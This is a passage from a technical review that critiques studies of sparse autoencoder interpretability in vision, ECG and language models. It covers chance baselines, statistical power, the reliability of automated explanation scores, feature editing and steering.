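The size of ViT-B's lead is less certain than its direction. The study used a heatmap method called RISE to estimate where each feature fires. When Colin and colleagues rescored the same clicks with a second method, HSIC, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell below both DINOv3 and CLIP. The test may also favour supervised models, which are trained to name categories of objects, because the SAEs' training images, the test images and the classifier that picked the features all came from ImageNet. Repeating the study on pictures unlike ImageNet's would show how much of the lead depends on using ImageNet.

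### Chance is not always 50%

Earlier studies used a different task. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) compares nine models using more than 130,000 human responses. Participants saw images that activate a unit strongly and images that activate it least, then chose which of two new images also activates it strongly, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

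However, people can also find the answer by elimination. If the least activating images show corn and so does one of the two new images, the other is probably correct, whatever the unit responds to. Colin and colleagues measured this shortcut on two of the nine models. They replaced the strongly activating images with images from the middle of each unit's ranking, which carry almost no information about it. Participants still did better than 50%:

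| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the earlier study | 83% | 80% |
| Accuracy with uninformative images | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Difference | 23.0 points | 26.4 points |
| Difference as a share of the room for improvement | 57.5% | 56.9% |

Subtracting the new baselines reverses the ranking, as Colin and colleagues point out. Another reasonable correction is to divide each gain by the room for improvement, which is 40 points for someone who starts at 60.0% and 46.4 for someone who starts at 53.6%. This correction, shown in the last row, leaves the two models practically tied, with ResNet-50 very slightly ahead. The reversal is also only 3.4 points, and sampling error in the two baselines adds about ±3 points of uncertainty. The control therefore discredits the original three-point lead, but it is weak evidence that ViT-B/32 is the more interpretable model.

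The clicking task has no wrong option to eliminate. Its score also corrects for heatmaps of different shapes. Let *p* be the clicked pixel's percentile in the heatmap, and *p*_μ the percentile of the heatmap's mean value:

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2mm] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p-p_\mu}{1-p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a feature fires in one small region, so that 80% of the pixels are below the mean. A click at the 90th percentile scores 0.75, and one at the 40th scores 0.25.

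Colin and colleagues call 0.5 the chance level, but that is the score for a click on a pixel of average activation. A click at a random position has an expected score of 0.75 − 0.5*p*_μ, which is 0.50 for a symmetric heatmap but only 0.35 in the example, so chance still differs between features. It is lower for features that fire in small regions, yet models with such features did better in the study, so this difference can't explain the main result.

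People who have no idea what a feature is probably click on the main object rather than at random, and a feature that matters for classification is likely to fire there too. Running the uninformative-image control on the new task would measure this, but the study reports that control only for the old task.

A version for cardiologists would have the same problem. If a feature fires on every QRS complex and each complex lasts 0.1 seconds, a random click on a ten-second trace will land on a complex 10% of the time at 60 beats per minute and 20% of the time at 120. Duan and Qiu report no study with human readers, so for the ECG models nobody has checked whether the accessibility ranking matches what cardiologists understand.

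### How much can six models show?

Across the six vision models, no human score had a significant correlation with performance on any of three tasks:

| Task | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
| Segmentation | −0.54 | −0.77 | −0.69 |
| Grouping parts of an object | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.12 |

Six models are too few to support Colin and colleagues' conclusion that interpretability and task performance are largely unrelated. With six data points, a correlation has to reach about 0.81 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level. If the true correlation were −0.6, a study of this size would detect it only about 22% of the time, and 80% power would require around 20 models. The approximate 95% interval for the first entry runs from −0.93 to 0.54, which includes both a severe trade-off and a moderate benefit.

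All six correlations with classification and segmentation are negative, which weakly suggests a trade-off. But the correlations aren't independent, because they involve the same six models and the human scores are highly correlated with each other. The data support only a narrower conclusion, that good task performance did not guarantee understandable features, because the foundation models led on classification but trailed ViT-B on interpretability.

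The positive findings need the same caution. Models whose features fire in small regions had higher scores, with correlations of 0.91 for localizability, 0.99 for plausibility and 0.82 for agreement. The paper and its appendices contain 33 correlations between a human score and some property of the models. A Bonferroni correction for 33 tests would require a *p*-value below 0.0015, and only the plausibility correlation meets that threshold. That result is also believable, since a small region gives people something definite to name. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that six models give little statistical power and make it hard to separate properties that vary together.

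### Could the SAEs explain the order?

Poor SAEs could have made the foundation models look worse than they are. The appendix has the figures to test this:

| Model | Localizability | *R*² | Features found again with a second seed | Localizability of those features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 0.860 | 0.715 | 80% | 0.864 |
| ViT-S | 0.803 | 0.715 | 65% | 0.802 |
| CLIP | 0.797 | 0.726 | 50% | 0.764 |
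| DINOv3 | 0.796 | 0.821 | 51% | 0.791 |
| SigLIP | 0.714 | 0.896 | 77% | 0.743 |
| DINOv2 | 0.710 | 0.802 | 84% | 0.698 |

The foundation models have better reconstruction than the supervised ones, so bad reconstruction can't be why they scored lower. ViT-S and ViT-B have almost the same *R*² but differ by 5.7 points in localizability.

Ranking the six models by *R*² nearly reverses their order by plausibility (a rank correlation of −0.94). With so few models, this may be a coincidence, or it may arise because some models' activations vary along few directions. The principal component analysis suggested for the ECG models would also test that explanation here.

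For the last two columns, Colin and colleagues trained a second SAE per model and counted a feature as reproduced if its best match had a cosine similarity above 0.5, a looser threshold than the usual 0.7. Keeping only these features changed a model's localizability by at most 0.033, and both supervised models still scored highest. This suggests that unstable features had little effect on the scores, but the check reuses the original clicks. Nobody rated the second SAEs' features, so it doesn't show how much a model's score would change with a new dictionary. DINOv2 has the most reproducible features but the lowest localizability, so measuring reproducibility can't replace asking people.

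### Can a language model stand in for people?

Human studies are slow and expensive, so most SAE papers use automated explanation scores, which test a language model's written description of each feature. These scores can be similar for trained and random models.

Language models match human judgments fairly well when both see the same material. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) scored features without using descriptions. They showed people and language models four texts that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and asked them to pick the odd one out. People were right 65% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Across 56 features, the human and language-model scores had a rank correlation of 0.85, though the human raters were the researchers themselves.

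Two other small checks gave similar results. In *C2R* (2026), GPT-5-mini matched three annotators on 97.3% of individual predictions for 30 features, but the correlation between the resulting feature scores was only 0.74. These figures are compatible because each annotator made 15 predictions per feature, so a single disagreement can move a feature's score by 0.07. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers who didn't know the automated scores rated 40 features, and the automated pass or fail verdicts matched theirs on 38 and 37 of them.

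None of these checks shows that the score would be the same with different examples. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested this by changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between features}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between features}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within a feature}}}$$

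An ICC near 1 means that features keep their scores when the procedure changes, and values below 0.5 count as poor. The table gives two of the four scores. In simulation, the language model predicts how active the feature is on each token, while in detection it only predicts whether the feature is active in each text.

| What changed | Simulation, Pythia-160M | Simulation, Apertus-8B | Detection, Pythia-160M | Detection, Apertus-8B |
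|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of example texts | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Text collection | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Model that writes the description | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.93 |

Rewording a feature's description barely changes its score, but drawing a different set of ten examples from the feature's top 100 can change the score almost completely. On Pythia-160M, the draw accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores, and the SAE's architecture accounted for less than 7%. The ten highest-scoring features under one draw overlapped with the ten highest-scoring under another little or no more than they would by chance.

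This is less of a problem when comparing whole models, because errors from the random draw largely cancel in an average over many features. If redrawing the examples shifts each feature's score by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.2, the shift in the average over 250 features has a standard deviation of only about 0.013. The ICC can also be low because the features are all about equally good, which leaves little variance between them.

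The choice of text collection is a more serious problem because it can shift all the scores in the same direction, and averaging over more features won't remove this shift. The average simulation score on Pythia-160M ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 depending on the collection. So two papers' scores are not comparable unless their procedures match. Within one study, researchers can use the same inputs, number of examples and explaining model for every model they compare, much as they match dictionary widths.

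van der Ben and colleagues compared pipeline choices with differences between three SAE designs, which were mostly small. Differences between foundation models might be larger, and their study doesn't measure them. They also used one scoring model, one layer per language model and at most 267 features per condition, and call their variance shares approximate. Their proposed check is cheap and worth adopting: repeat the scoring with several random draws, and distrust feature-level results if the ICC is below 0.5 or the top features overlap less than twice as much as chance predicts.

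### Changing a feature instead of reading it

A correlation can't show what happens when someone changes a feature. Duan and Qiu tested this on the last layer of the ECG models. They edited activations and observed how the outputs of frozen readouts changed. These readouts estimate the clinical measurements from the activation. A clean edit would, for example, raise the estimated QRS duration without changing unrelated estimates.

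Comparing SAE features with native coordinates is fair only if both edits have the same intended effect. Suppose a native edit raises the QRS readout by 0.50 and disturbs the other readouts by 0.60, while an SAE edit raises it by 0.10 and disturbs the others by 0.11. The SAE edit disturbs the others less mainly because it also raises the QRS readout less. If the native edit were scaled down to raise the QRS readout by 0.10, it would disturb the others by 0.12, almost the same as the SAE edit.

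The matched-effect design handles this as follows:

1. Give both methods 768 candidates, which are all the native coordinates on one side and a fixed subset of the 6,144 SAE features on the other.
2. For each concept, use training patients to choose the five best candidates and find their typical values in patients with a high value of the concept.
3. Move the five values part of the way towards those typical values. Use validation patients to set the distance so that both methods change the target readout equally, by at least 0.05 and at most 0.25 standard deviations.
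4. Freeze everything and measure the spillover on test patients, as the root mean square change in readouts from other families of concepts.

A concept counted only if the required effect was achievable with all three SAE seeds. The spillover ratio below is the spillover divided by the size of the intended change:

| Model | Concepts that passed (of 49) | Spillover ratio, native | Spillover ratio, SAE |
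|---|---|---|---|
| CARDIAC-FM | 5 | 1.61 | 0.97 |
| CSFM | 11 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| ECG-JEPA | 15 | 1.44 | 0.69 |
| HuBERT-ECG | 10 | 1.32 | 1.14 |
| ST-MEM | 10 | 1.68 | 0.74 |

SAE features had less spillover than native coordinates in all five models, and every difference was significant after correction. This is the clearest advantage of the SAEs in the benchmark. They are better for changing one estimate without disturbing the rest, though native coordinates are still better for reading a measurement.

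Spillover was large even in ECG-JEPA, where the typical disturbance elsewhere was 69% of the intended change. In HuBERT-ECG, it was larger than the intended change. The edits were also very small. Dividing the published difference in spillover by the difference in ratio gives intended changes of roughly 0.07 to 0.08 standard deviations, or about one beat per minute if heart rate has a standard deviation of 15 beats per minute.

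The test covers 51 of the 294 combinations of model and concept. ECG-FM is missing because it didn't pass the gate, and the paper doesn't explain why. The ratios aren't suitable for ranking the models, because CARDIAC-FM's average covers five concepts and ECG-JEPA's covers 15. A ranking would have to use only the concepts that passed in every model, and there may be very few of them.

### Why a changed readout is not a clinical mechanism

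The readout is something the researchers fitted to the activations. If it is linear, like the ridge probes used elsewhere in the benchmark, it estimates a concept as **v** · **x** plus a constant. An edit that adds **δ** to the activation then changes the estimate by

$$\Delta = \mathbf{v}\cdot\boldsymbol{\delta}$$

This holds for any **v** and **δ**, whether or not the foundation model ever uses that direction. The edit also happens at the last layer, so no later layers process it. The experiment therefore measures how neatly the SAE's directions line up with the readouts' directions, which is a useful but purely geometric fact.

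Editing a middle layer and running the remaining layers would show whether the model itself uses the feature. If widening the "QRS feature" made a classifier on the last layer more likely to report left bundle branch block, the feature would affect the model's later computation. This would still be evidence only about the model, not about the patient's heart. Duan and Qiu say explicitly that their benchmark does not establish physiological mechanisms or clinical utility.

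Some spillover may even be correct. The QT interval normally shortens as the heart speeds up, so an edit that raises heart rate but leaves the QT estimate unchanged represents an unusual patient. If the two measurements belong to different concept families, the score penalises the more realistic edit, which changes both.

Another approach is to change the input. Klotz and colleagues alter one attribute of an image and test whether the matching feature responds selectively and in the expected direction. They found that a wider dictionary can weaken this response. For ECGs, one could widen every QRS complex in a recording by 20 milliseconds without changing the timing of the heartbeats, then check that the QRS feature rises and the heart-rate feature does not change. This would test what the feature responds to without relying on a fitted readout.

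### Do interpretable features work better for steering?

Steering means adding a feature's direction to a language model's activations while it writes, to push the text towards a concept. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs across three language models, using five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity. They gave each SAE an automated interpretability score and a steering score, which is higher when the text expresses the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently.

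Kendall's τ between the interpretability and steering scores was 0.30, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. The more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The true relation may be stronger, because noise in the automated scores can weaken the measured correlation.

The relation between the two scores varied with sparsity. Among the sparsest SAEs, with about 50 active features, τ was 0.54, but it fell to 0.18 at 160 and was slightly negative at 520 and 820. The average τ over comparisons at matched sparsity was 0.17, with an interval that includes zero. Some of the overall relation may therefore come from sparsity affecting both scores.

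Wang and colleagues then kept only the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next word. Steering scores roughly doubled, rising on Gemma-2-2B from 0.133 to 0.328 out of a maximum of 2. They report that the link between interpretability and usefulness disappears after this selection, with a τ of −0.07. But that figure relates interpretability to the percentage gain from selection, not to steering performance. Suppose an interpretable SAE improves from 0.20 to 0.40 and a less interpretable one from 0.10 to 0.25. The second gains more, 150% against 100%, but the first still steers better. Correlating interpretability with the steering scores after selection would test the claim directly, without training any new SAEs.
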